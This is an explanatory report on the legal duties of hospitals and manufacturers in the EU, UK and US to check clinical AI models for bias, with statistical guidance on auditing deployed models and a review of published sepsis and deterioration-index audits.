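An emergency triage system is on the list, so the assessment can be compulsory for it even if it is also a device. The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. A private hospital that treats publicly funded emergency patients probably provides a public service. A clinic that treats only paying patients has a better case for exemption, though the Act's recitals give healthcare as an example of a public service.

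Article 27 requires the hospital to describe how, when and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, what specific harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what will happen if the harm occurs. It doesn't require the hospital to measure anything. For a triage model, a careful hospital might write that patients who speak little of the local language describe their symptoms less fully, so the model could rank them too low. It could add that it will compare their waiting times with those of other patients every quarter and stop using the ranking if the difference exceeds ten minutes, and the assessment would then contain most of an audit plan. Another hospital could write only that "vulnerable patients" face "a risk of inaccurate results" and that staff will handle complaints.

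The hospital must base its account of the harms partly on the manufacturer's instructions. If the instructions don't give results by patient group, the hospital has to guess. In similar cases it may reuse an earlier assessment, or one that the provider wrote, and since July 2026 it can include parts of its data protection assessment. Reuse saves work, but a provider writing an assessment can't know which languages a hospital's patients speak. The hospital must send its results to the market surveillance authority on a template from the EU's AI Office, and update the information if it thinks something has changed.

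### A stronger duty on British public hospitals

Articles 26 and 27 of the EU AI Act do not apply to National Health Service hospitals, but these hospitals may have a clearer duty to look for bias. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales applied this duty to South Wales Police, which had trialled facial recognition software in public places. The force lost on this point because it had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not release the police from their duty.

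The same reasoning should apply to an NHS hospital that uses a triage tool without asking how it performs in women or in ethnic minorities. However, the case was about policing, and no court appears to have applied it to a clinical model. The case also leaves open how much checking is enough. A hospital that obtained good subgroup results from the manufacturer and had an expert review them might comply without testing the tool on its own patients.

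### The American rule on decision support tools

The ban on discrimination in section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to nearly all American hospitals because they receive federal money. The federal regulation *45 CFR 92.210* (2024) adds two duties for "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals have an "ongoing duty" to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each such tool, they must then make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination.

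The rule covers more than medical devices. In 2024 the department's Office for Civil Rights, or OCR, defined the tools as anything, automated or not, that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions. This includes AI, flowcharts, equations, paper guidelines and programs used to decide whether an insurer will pay for treatment. A sepsis alert falls under the rule even if its developer designed it to fall outside the FDA's device rules. An insurer's program that ranks patients for extra care can also be covered, because an insurer that receives federal money must comply in all its operations. The rule excludes billing, medical coding, scheduling and staffing tools when they are unrelated to clinical decisions.

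One of OCR's main examples is an equation for estimating kidney function from creatinine, rather than an AI model. For years, this common equation multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. A result of 18 for a White patient became 20.9 for a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine. American patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant when the estimate falls to 20, so only the White patient would qualify. OCR suggests that a hospital could comply by switching to the newer equation, which omits race.

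The rule works well for that equation because race was an explicit input, but it works less well for AI. CXRDetectAI analyses an image, and unless it also reads the patient's age or sex from the file, it has no input that measures a protected characteristic. The hospital would then have no duty to list the model or mitigate its risks, even if the model missed twice as many collapsed lungs in women as in men. Yet the hospital would have to list a model that used age as an input and worked equally well at every age.

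A model can still infer protected characteristics that are left out of its inputs. In a 2022 paper in *Lancet Digital Health*, Gichoya and colleagues found that AI models could identify patients' recorded race from X-rays alone, which radiologists can't do. OCR doesn't require hospitals to search for tools that use indirect measures of these characteristics, because there are too many possibilities, but it tells them to be careful with tools known to use them. The general ban on discrimination still covers CXRDetectAI, even though hospitals have no duty to check it for such measures.

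### What counts as a reasonable effort

OCR listed four things it may consider when it judges a hospital's efforts to identify tools:

- the hospital's size and resources, so that it expects more from a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer
- whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended or customised it
- whether the developer gave it information about possible discrimination or the tool's inputs
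- whether it has a process for evaluating tools, such as questioning developers, reading medical journals or analysing complaints

None of these tests the tool's accuracy on the hospital's own patients, and a hospital doesn't have to obtain the developer's data sets. But if it knows, or should know, that a tool could discriminate, it should consult public sources or ask the developer. OCR says a hospital might learn this from sources such as journal articles, news reports of reliable studies and notices from professional associations. After the publicity about pulse oximeters, for example, a hospital could hardly say it had no reason to suspect them.

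Some commenters wanted OCR to require staff training, notices to patients or annual reports as mitigation, but OCR refused to make any particular step compulsory. It encourages written policies, monitoring and training, and decides each case on its facts. The effort it expects also depends on the input. Race is "highly suspect", but a hospital may only need to show good clinical evidence for using age.

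Hospitals and doctors objected during the consultation that nobody could audit every algorithm in a hospital and that they often don't know how the tools they buy work. Some wanted protection from liability if they used a tool as intended, and one commenter wanted manufacturers to be strictly liable instead. OCR rejected both proposals. FDA authorisation is no defence because, as OCR points out, bias can arise when a hospital starts using an authorised device.

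### In force, but with doubtful enforcement

Hospitals had to comply with the rule by 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025). That October, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation, causing some confusion about what remains. The court vacated only provisions that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity, and section 92.210 is not among them. A Federal Register notice (2026) lists the vacated provisions and confirms that the others remain in force. The official eCFR still contained the regulation in July 2026.

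In 2025, the American College of Radiology found it unclear whether the department would enforce the rule, because its priorities had changed, it had reorganised, and it had removed several compliance resources from its website. President Trump's order against disparate impact enforcement makes federal action over unequal error rates even less likely. Patients can sue under section 1557, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs can't bring disparate impact claims under the main federal ban on race discrimination in funded programmes. Courts have disagreed about whether the same limit applies to section 1557. For now, a hospital that makes no effort to comply probably runs little legal risk, although a later administration could enforce the same rule.

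### What hospitals are told about a model

A hospital needs to know what goes into its models to comply with section 92.210. OCR largely left this to another part of the health department, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic record software. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to HHS (2023).

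ONC's rule, known as HTI-1, required record software to have 31 "source attribute" fields for predictive tools and 13 for tools based on published evidence, as ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) explains. Since January 2025, users have been able to see who built and funded a predictive tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, what data it learned from and how well it performs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives a fuller list. Several fields covered how the developer had measured fairness in test data and in outside data, and how often it would check again. The developer could mark some of these as unavailable, but a purchasing committee would learn something from that too.

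The rule had a large gap because developers of record software had to fill in the fields only for tools they supplied as part of their own products. Under ONC's *Decision support interventions*, these included other companies' tools if the developer had explicitly offered customers the means to use them. If a hospital bought a sepsis model elsewhere and connected it on its own initiative, the fields could stay empty.

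ONC's proposed deregulatory rule, HTI-5, would remove the requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* attributes the proposal to a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a February letter to ONC about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

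The final rule came out on 26 October 2026. Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) reports that ONC removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria, although it had wanted to remove 34. But ONC kept to its plan on AI. According to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026), the final rule eliminates the source attributes for AI tools. It apparently also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of those tools. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets 1 January 2027 for the rest.

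ONC's point about clinical utility is partly right, since a doctor who sees a sepsis alert won't stop to read 31 fields about it. But the people most likely to use the information are those who choose tools and check them afterwards, and usefulness at the bedside is the wrong measure for them. Two years is also a short time to demonstrate a benefit.

The change weakens section 92.210, although the section's text stays the same. OCR expected the two rules to work "in tandem", and it cited ONC's disclosures when it declined to write its own transparency requirements. Hospitals still have a duty to identify tools that use race or sex, but developers of health record software no longer have to tell them which tools do. OCR considers what a developer disclosed when it judges a hospital's efforts, so it may expect less of a hospital whose supplier discloses nothing. Developers can still publish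 the information voluntarily, and a large hospital can insist on it before buying.

### Voluntary guidance, accreditation and state laws

Private bodies have asked for more than federal law requires. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance has seven elements, including governance, quality monitoring, and risk and bias assessment. It advises hospitals to find out whether a tool's developers tested it for bias and used data from patients similar to the hospital's own, and to keep monitoring the tool once it is in use. The two organisations also announced detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification.

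A hospital can ignore the guidance and keep its accreditation unless the Joint Commission turns the guidance into an accreditation standard. Many hospitals use their accreditation to show that they qualify for Medicare payments, so such a standard could influence them more than an unenforced civil rights rule. Another accreditor, URAC, launched an accreditation for healthcare AI in 2025 with separate tracks for developers and users. Accreditors mostly examine policies and records, so accreditation is better evidence that a hospital has a process for finding bias than that its models are free of it.

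State laws on medical AI mostly concern disclosure or insurers. Texas has required healthcare providers to tell patients about AI in their care since January 2026. The same law bans developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate, but under it a disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. A hospital could therefore use a model with very unequal error rates without violating the law. In California, insurers that use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary must apply it fairly and periodically review its performance and outcomes. This is closer to an audit, but it doesn't apply to a hospital's diagnostic tools.

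Colorado went furthest in 2024 with a law that required users of AI in important decisions, including healthcare decisions, to assess their systems for algorithmic discrimination every year. But it exempted systems authorised by the FDA, so it would not have required an audit of CXRDetectAI. Legislators delayed the law in 2025 to reconsider its contents, so the original text is a poor guide to what Colorado hospitals must do now.

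### How many hospitals test their models

Many hospitals test models without a clear legal duty to do so. In a 2025 paper in *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey answered by 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had used data from their own health system to test models for accuracy, and 44% had used it to test for bias. About 36% of all the hospitals that responded therefore used models without having tested them locally for bias.

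ONC's analysis of the 2024 survey gives higher figures. Of the 71% of hospitals that used predictive AI connected to their record system, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% after they had started using it. Hospitals probably did more testing than the year before, but a rise in bias evaluation from 44% to 74% is hard to believe, and the two analyses may not have counted the same things as an evaluation. The figures are also self-reported. A hospital could truthfully report that it had evaluated for bias whether it compared men with women once, for one model out of 20, or compared six groups every quarter against a fixed threshold.

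Both analyses found large differences between hospitals. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in a larger health system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Small and rural hospitals also used it less. In the earlier data, hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or built their own models. Poorer hospitals are therefore less likely to use these models, and less likely to test the ones they use. This is worrying because their patients often differ most from those in a manufacturer's study.

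Nong and colleagues also found that 79% of the hospitals with models got some from the company that supplied their record system. Hundreds of hospitals may therefore use the same sepsis alert, and each has to decide for itself whether to test it.

### Who should do the audit

In October 2026, Vaidya reported that provider groups were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argued that manufacturers are best equipped to evaluate the devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

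There are good reasons for the manufacturer to do this checking. It knows how the model works and what data it learned from, and it can fix the problems it finds. It can also do the work once instead of leaving hundreds of hospitals to repeat it, and combine enough cases to study small groups. UC San Diego and Robert Califf, the former FDA commissioner, doubt that health systems are able to do this checking, and the survey results suggest that poorer hospitals are the least able. If the law relied on hospitals alone, rich teaching hospitals would audit their models, but small rural ones might not.

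Only the hospital has the local patients and knows what happened to them, so the manufacturer can't count missed cases without its help. Pooled results can also hide a local failure. Suppose 20 hospitals use a program to detect collapsed lungs, and each has the same number of women with the condition. The program catches 95% of cases in women at 19 of the hospitals but 70% at the last, which has an old scanner in its women's outpatient clinic. Overall, it catches 93.75% of cases in women. If it catches 95% of cases in men at every hospital, the manufacturer will see a gap of 1.25 percentage points between men and women, although the gap at the last hospital is 25 points.

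Some bias also comes from how staff respond to a model's output, and only the hospital can detect it. If nurses respond to a sepsis alert within 10 minutes for most patients but take up to 25 minutes for patients who need an interpreter, the model may still be equally accurate for everyone, in which case the manufacturer has nothing to fix.

The hospitals' argument is therefore strongest for tests of the model itself and weakest for tests of how it works at a particular hospital. It would make sense for manufacturers to run the main comparison on pooled results, and for hospitals to supply the outcomes and check how the model works with their own scanners, patients and staff. The law divides the work differently. EU law gives manufacturers the main duty to monitor, although they depend on hospitals for the outcomes. In the United States, hospitals must look for discrimination, but they need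 manufacturers to explain the model.

### Dividing the work by contract

A hospital and a manufacturer can use the purchase contract to divide any duties that the law does not assign to either of them. The terms below are an invented example for a hospital that buys CXRDetectAI.

| Subject | NeurocareAI | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | Gives results by sex, age, ethnicity and scanner, with the number of cases in each group | Gives its mix of patients and a list of its scanners |
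| Data | Lets the hospital export the tag and software version for every X-ray | Matches tags to radiologists' final reports and keeps them for three years |
| Yearly comparison | Combines totals from all its customers and reports the results to each | Calculates its own totals by group and sends them without patient records |
| New versions | Announces them in advance, with new results by group | Tests them on its own scanners before relying on the tags |
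| Suspension | Charges nothing while the tool is off for a safety reason | Names the person who may switch it off |

Hospitals can easily forget the contract term on exporting tags, and it is hard to add later. If a hospital can see each tag only on the screen of its image archive, staff would have to copy thousands by hand. A term that let hospitals share their results with each other would also help, because a hospital with ten cases in a small group can learn little from its own results.

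OCR says organisations covered by section 1557 can't "contract away" their civil rights obligations, so a hospital that used a discriminatory tool would remain liable even if NeurocareAI had promised to test it. At best, the hospital could recover its losses from the company afterwards.

The other difficulty is bargaining power. A large health system can refuse to buy without subgroup results, but a rural hospital will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms. The AI Act doesn't help much. Article 25 requires a written agreement between a provider and the companies that supply parts of its system, and lets the AI Office recommend model terms for it, but has no equivalent for the contract between a provider and a hospital. Public hospitals in the EU can start from model clauses for public buyers of AI, which a group supported by the Commission updated in 2025, but suppliers don't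 have to accept them.

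## How to audit a deployed model for bias

No rule now in force prescribes a method for auditing a clinical model in routine use, so the manufacturer or hospital that runs the audit has to design one. The calculations are short, and most of the work goes into finding enough patients who had the condition, including those the model missed.

### The steps, and where the results go

The plan below, with invented entries, is for a manufacturer's audit of CXRDetectAI. EU law already requires the company to keep most of these files. US law doesn't require the audit for most devices, but a company that ran one would keep the results in its quality system.

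| Step | Entry | File in the EU | File in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and purpose | Version 2.1, standard cut-off, chest X-rays of adults | Technical documentation | Medical device file |
| Groups and measure | Sensitivity for collapsed lung, by ethnicity, sex, age band and scanner | Post-market surveillance plan | Monitoring procedure |
| Threshold | Investigate a gap of 5 points. Restrict use if the whole 95% interval is above 5 | Post-market surveillance plan | Risk management file |
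| Data | Tags and radiologists' final reports from ten hospitals | Clinical follow-up plan | Feedback records |
| Result | Caught 180 of 200 cases in the majority and 160 of 200 in the minority | Clinical follow-up report | Data analysis records |
| Cause | Most of the extra misses were on portable X-rays | Risk management file | Risk management file |
| Decision | Investigate portable X-rays and repeat in six months | Periodic safety update report | Corrective action file |

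A hospital that runs its own audit would keep the plan and results, and send the findings to the manufacturer. In the United States, it could also use them as evidence that it made reasonable efforts under section 92.210.

An auditor has to record a model's local tuning and its cut-off (the score that triggers an alert) as well as its version, because the version number alone may not identify the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of a sepsis alert from Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software. All four health systems in the study had tuned the model on their own past patients before switching it on. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have needed to set the cut-off at 14, and Emory Healthcare at 37.

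Auditors should choose which patient groups to compare based on the model's intended purpose and known weaknesses, and use a measure that reflects how mistakes affect patients. For sepsis alerts, *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) recommends comparing the share of missed cases at a fixed alarm rate. The fixed rate matters because almost any model misses fewer cases if it raises more alarms.

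The plan must also define what counts as one case. In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) examined another Epic model, which estimates every 15 minutes whether an inpatient is about to get much worse. Its AUC was 0.759 when they counted every score, but 0.685 when they counted only the highest score from each hospital stay. Counting every score gives more weight to patients with long stays. And because the more than five million scores came from only 13,737 patients, an auditor who treated the scores as independent would greatly overstate the precision of the results.

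The threshold is a judgment about harm, so clinicians should help set it before anyone sees the results. In the table, the observed gap is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 17. The company can be fairly confident that a gap exists, but not that it exceeds 5 points, so its rule requires an investigation and not yet a restriction.

The data should include patients the model never scored. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, and the developer advises against using scores in that situation. If one group waits longer for blood tests, an audit of scored patients alone will miss part of the harm. The audit should also report patients with no recorded ethnicity as a separate group. In the study by Byrd and colleagues, the largest overall shortfall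 was among patients who chose not to state their ethnicity.

An audit may find no gap because none exists, because the group was too small, or because the auditor examined the wrong feature. Roy and colleagues point out that the printed result looks the same in each case. The report should therefore state the smallest gap the audit could reliably have detected.

To look for the causes of a gap between groups, the auditor can compare the groups again within each scanner, ward and level of severity, and ask radiologists to reread a sample of the missed cases without knowing the patient's group. Automated tools for this should be used with care. Roy and colleagues built one to judge whether a gap came from the model's use of proxies for group membership or from unreliable outcome data. On synthetic patients, it classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. When they gave it the wrong list of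 proxies, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model's use of proxies had caused the gap, and it gave no sign that it had failed.

Finally, someone with authority signs and dates a decision, even if the result is inconclusive. When an audit gives a group high priority, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) suggests collecting more data, temporarily adjusting the estimates, or restricting the model's use until further evaluation.

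### How many patients an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to tell a sensitivity of 90% in one group from 80% in another. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting a gap when none exists. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a gap of the stated size when it does exist. If both groups have the same number of ill patients, the number needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

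where p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. For 0.9 and 0.8, the result is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 ill patients in each group.

Only ill patients count towards this total. If 2% of patients have the condition and the smaller group makes up 8% of patients, only 1.6 in every 1,000 patients are both ill and in that group. The auditor would need data from about 125,000 patients. A hospital that sees 25,000 a year would take five years to collect that, and the manufacturer would probably have released a new version of the model by then.

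The calculation slightly overestimates how many cases the smaller group needs, because the larger group would have supplied about 2,300 cases in the same time. With that many cases, the larger group's sensitivity can be estimated very precisely, so about 130 cases in the smaller group would be enough if that group has the lower sensitivity. Collecting those 130 cases would still take more than three years.

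The audit takes much less time if several hospitals pool their results or if the auditor settles for detecting only larger gaps. The figures in the table are rounded and still use the simpler assumption of equal groups.

| Sensitivities compared | Ill patients per group | All patients | One hospital | Ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 85% | 680 | 425,000 | 17 years | 20 months |
| 90% and 80% | 200 | 125,000 | 5 years | 6 months |
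| 90% and 75% | 100 | 62,500 | 2½ years | 3 months |
| 90% and 70% | 60 | 37,500 | 18 months | 2 months |

Detecting a gap half as large takes more than three times as many patients. This makes it hard to keep a promise to act on a 5-point gap, such as the one in the plan for CXRDetectAI. With 200 cases in each group, an audit would find a true 5-point gap statistically significant only about one time in three. A hospital that aims to detect only gaps of 20 points or more gets its answer sooner, but it may leave a 10-point gap in place, which means 100 more missed cases for every 1,000 ill patients in the affected group.

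Pooling also requires the hospitals to use the same model version, definitions and ethnic categories. The auditor should compare the groups within each hospital and then average the gaps, giving more weight to hospitals with more cases. Combining all the patients before comparing groups could mix differences between hospitals into the ethnic gap, as in the earlier example of two districts.

The average can also hide a failure at one site. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* examines equally accurate models that disagree about the same patient. Its measure of a patient group's exposure to this problem ranged from 0.032 to 0.394 across 145 hospitals, so it recommends repeating the audit at each site. The hospital in the example would see about 40 ill patients from the smaller group each year. Within a year, it could reliably detect only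 gaps of about 20 points or more, but that could still be enough to reveal a faulty scanner or a wrong setting.

### When outcomes are late, missing or changed by treatment

Radiologists read every X-ray that CXRDetectAI tags, so a hospital soon learns about most of the cases the model misses. When a model predicts future events, the hospital may have to wait months or years to learn whether the predictions were right. The usual remedy is to test the model against an earlier outcome. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* gives the example of a model that predicts 30-day survival, which a hospital could monitor by checking how accurately it predicts five-day survival. This makes the test somewhat less valid. If patients in one group tend to die later in their illness, the five-day test could miss bias in the 30-day predictions.

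A more serious problem arises when doctors test only the patients whom the model flags. Suppose two groups each include 100 people with a cancer, and the model flags 90 of them in group A and 70 in group B. All the flagged patients have a biopsy. Of the patients with cancer whom the model missed, five in each group return with symptoms and are diagnosed, and the hospital never hears about the rest. The model's sensitivity then appears to be 94.7% (90 of 95) in group A and 93.3% (70 of 75) in group B, a gap of 1.4 percentage points when the true gap is 20.

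The standard remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged patients in each group and scale up the result. This takes many examinations because few of these patients are ill. If group B has 4,500 unflagged patients, 30 of whom have cancer, a 10% sample means 450 extra examinations and will find about three cancers. Scaling up gives the correct figure of 30 missed cases, but the uncertainty range is about 6 to 88, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 44% to 92%. Taking more of the sample from patients just below the cut-off helps, since they are more likely to be ill. If the test is invasive, the hospital may have to follow these patients up instead and wait longer for the result.

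Treatment can distort the outcomes even when the hospital knows all of them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors see the warning and give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure stays up. The warning then counts as a false alarm. This can make the model appear to perform differently between groups when it does not, as in the following invented figures.

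| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would deteriorate without treatment | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged in time | 80 | 80 |
| Flagged, and treatment prevents the event | 60 | 20 |
| Flagged, but deteriorate anyway | 20 | 60 |
| Not flagged, and deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 50% | 75% |

The model works equally well for both groups, but it looks worse for group A because patients in that group get better treatment. An auditor who relied on the figures alone would try to correct the model in the wrong direction.

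*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* discusses a direct remedy: withholding the model's output for a random selection of patients and measuring its accuracy in them. This works, but it becomes hard to defend once doctors rely on the model, because the selected patients may get worse care. A hospital can avoid this problem by running the model before it goes live and recording its scores without showing them to anyone. This is as safe as having no model, but the hospital learns little about how staff will respond to the alerts, and the results go out of date. The third option is to estimate statistically what would have happened without treatment. This leaves care unchanged, but the hospital generally needs to have recorded why doctors treated some patients and not others.

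### Repeated tests, many groups and overlapping groups

A hospital that tests each quarter's new data for bias at the 5% significance level has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the model is fair, and a 64% chance in five years. The usual remedy, borrowed from clinical trials, is to fix the number of tests in advance and apply a stricter significance level to each. With Pocock's method, five tests on accumulating data would each use a level of about 1.6%, and the audit may need up to 23% more cases than a single test would.

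Another option is a CUSUM chart, which adds up small departures from the expected result and raises an alarm when the total crosses a chosen limit. In simulations by Roy and colleagues, false alarms and missed changes depended far more on the set of synthetic patients than on the disease, so a limit tuned on one population did not transfer to another. A manufacturer therefore can't simply send every customer the same limit.

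Testing many groups at once also raises the chance of a false finding. With 15 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 54%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For ten comparisons, this raises the number of cases needed in each group from about 200 to 330, and small groups are the least likely to have that many. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the reported gaps. It is less strict, so it detects more of the real gaps, but some of the hospital's investigations will find nothing. Naming a few main comparisons in advance and treating the others as leads to follow up also helps.

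An auditor who looks at one characteristic at a time can also miss a gap. Suppose a model catches 95% of cases in younger men and older women but 85% in older men and younger women, with equal numbers of cases in each group. Its sensitivity is then 90% in men, women, younger patients and older patients, and the gap appears only when the auditor combines sex and age. Byrd and colleagues tried to analyse combinations of characteristics, but many contained few patients or none.

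One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimate for a small group towards the overall result. Suppose a model catches 90% of cases overall but only 10 of 20 in one combination. If the auditor adds 20 imaginary cases at the overall rate, the estimate becomes 28 out of 40, or 70%. If the model had caught 500 of 1,000 cases, the same adjustment would give about 51%, because the real data would outweigh the imaginary cases. Shrinkage prevents many false alarms about tiny groups, but it also makes a small group that really does fare badly look better than it should, so the report should also give the raw count.

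### The 2025 proposal for routine monitoring

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing occasional manual checks with tests with stated error rates. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. The proposal covers models that predict or diagnose, not generative AI.

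The first stage tests whether the data have changed. Patients may be older, the disease may be more common, or a new treatment guideline may have altered how symptoms relate to outcomes. If something has changed, the second stage tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, τ, which the user sets on clinical grounds:

earlier performance − current performance > τ

A related test compares current performance with a fixed minimum. A third measures how errors are distributed across groups, so it can detect a decline in performance for one group even if the average hasn't changed.

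The proposal would improve on much current practice because it requires someone to choose a threshold and an error rate in advance. But it mostly compares a model with its own past, so, like a drift alarm, it would miss a gap between groups that has existed since release. A hospital could fix this by applying the minimum standard to each group separately.

The other weakness is that these tests treat the model as still good enough until the data show otherwise, and a small group seldom provides enough data to show a problem. A regulator could reverse the burden of proof by requiring the manufacturer to show that the gap is smaller than τ. If the model were 90% sensitive in both groups, ruling out a 10-point gap would take about 140 cases in each, and ruling out a 5-point gap would take about 560. Manufacturers would then have a reason to look for patients from small groups, though some useful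 products might never pass.

Dolin and colleagues report no experiment and leave several problems open, including how to find the groups that a decline affects most. They also stress that true outcomes are scarce. They suggest, among other things, having clinicians check the model's least certain predictions, which could find errors faster than checking a random sample.

### Finding groups that nobody has named

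An auditor can compare only the groups in the records, but the patients a model fails may have something else in common. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could find such groups by itself in CheXpertPlus, a public collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed patient information. They used 80% of the images for training their own model to recognise an enlarged heart, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing.

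A second, general-purpose AI model, trained on ordinary pictures, turned each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance. A clustering program used these numbers and the first model's predictions to sort the X-rays into 15 groups. The program didn't use the correct diagnoses, so it could also sort new, unlabelled images. The researchers then measured the first model's accuracy in each group and checked which recorded characteristics were unusually common there.

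| | Groups from patient and image records | Groups the software found |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| Sensitivity | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| Groups whose sensitivity differed significantly from other images | 6 of 17 | 7 of 15 |

Some of the groups made medical sense, though others had no explanation in the records. One contained many images of men with a high body mass index, and the model detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in it. Another contained many pacemakers, and when the researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on 200 separately labelled images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. They also planted two artificial marks in a copy of the data, and the software separated all four combinations of marks.

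The wide range of sensitivities is weaker evidence than it looks, because the software used the model's own predictions to form the groups. If patients are divided into those a model flagged and those it didn't, sensitivity will be 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, even if the model works equally well for everyone. The study's most extreme group partly fits this pattern, since the model called nearly every X-ray in it positive, giving a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. That group was the only one of the 15 whose AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, differed significantly from that of the other images. A comparison with groups formed from the predictions alone would have shown how much the images' appearance added.

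Bissoto and colleagues argue that their method supports surveillance under Articles 83 and 84 of the MDR. A manufacturer would run it on validation data, assign each new patient to a group, and raise an alert if the model had done badly in that group. The alert would trigger the procedures in the surveillance plan.

The claim holds in a limited sense. Article 83 lets the manufacturer choose the method, so a company could include subgroup discovery in its plan. Subgroup discovery also works without ethnicity data or access to the model's internals, which would suit a hospital or an outside auditor. It could find a problem like the one with pacemakers, which the company could then test in the ordinary way.

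This method doesn't do the surveillance by itself. The study used a research model and a random split of one existing data set, so it contains no evidence about a device after release. An alert that a patient belongs to a group on which the model performs poorly only repeats what the company learned from its validation data. Someone still has to collect outcomes to find out whether the model is right about current patients. The groups also depend on the tools used to find them. Replacing the general-purpose model with one trained on biomedical images produced similar gaps, but the groups had different characteristics, including more lung disease. A notified body could reasonably ask why a company had monitored one set of groups and not the other. A hospital also can't do much with a warning about "group 6" if nobody knows what the patients in that group have in common.

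### Three published audits

The sepsis study by Wong and colleagues is the clearest example of an audit of a model in live use. It covered 227,091 hospital encounters, including 7,401 with sepsis, at four American health systems, starting when each switched to the new version of the model. The overall AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems. The researchers compared AUC by age, sex, race and ethnicity at each system and found no major differences except those that tracked how common sepsis was in each group. The systems did not share patient records with each other.

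Even this large study included only 198 sepsis cases in Asian patients, about the number needed to tell 90% from 80%, and no single system had more than 68. AUC was also a limited measure. If a model scored every patient in one group 10 points lower, its AUC in that group would not change, but it would miss more cases at the hospital's cut-off. The study counted sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so if they overlooked sepsis more often in one group, the audit would leave out those cases.

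The alerts may also have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that defined a sepsis case, which would make the model look more accurate. The researchers found sepsis rates similar to earlier ones, and an older alert had already been running at all four systems, so this effect was probably small. The paper reports no change in how the systems used the model after the fairness audit. It advises other hospitals to test the model locally and silence repeated alerts.

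Byrd and colleagues studied eight Midwestern hospitals that ran the Deterioration Index without showing clinicians its scores, so the scores could not affect treatment. From January to May 2021, patients died, went on a ventilator or moved to intensive care in 1,436 of 13,918 hospital stays. The model's sensitivity for these outcomes, relative to White patients, was 0.64 times as high in American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 1.21 times as high in Black patients.

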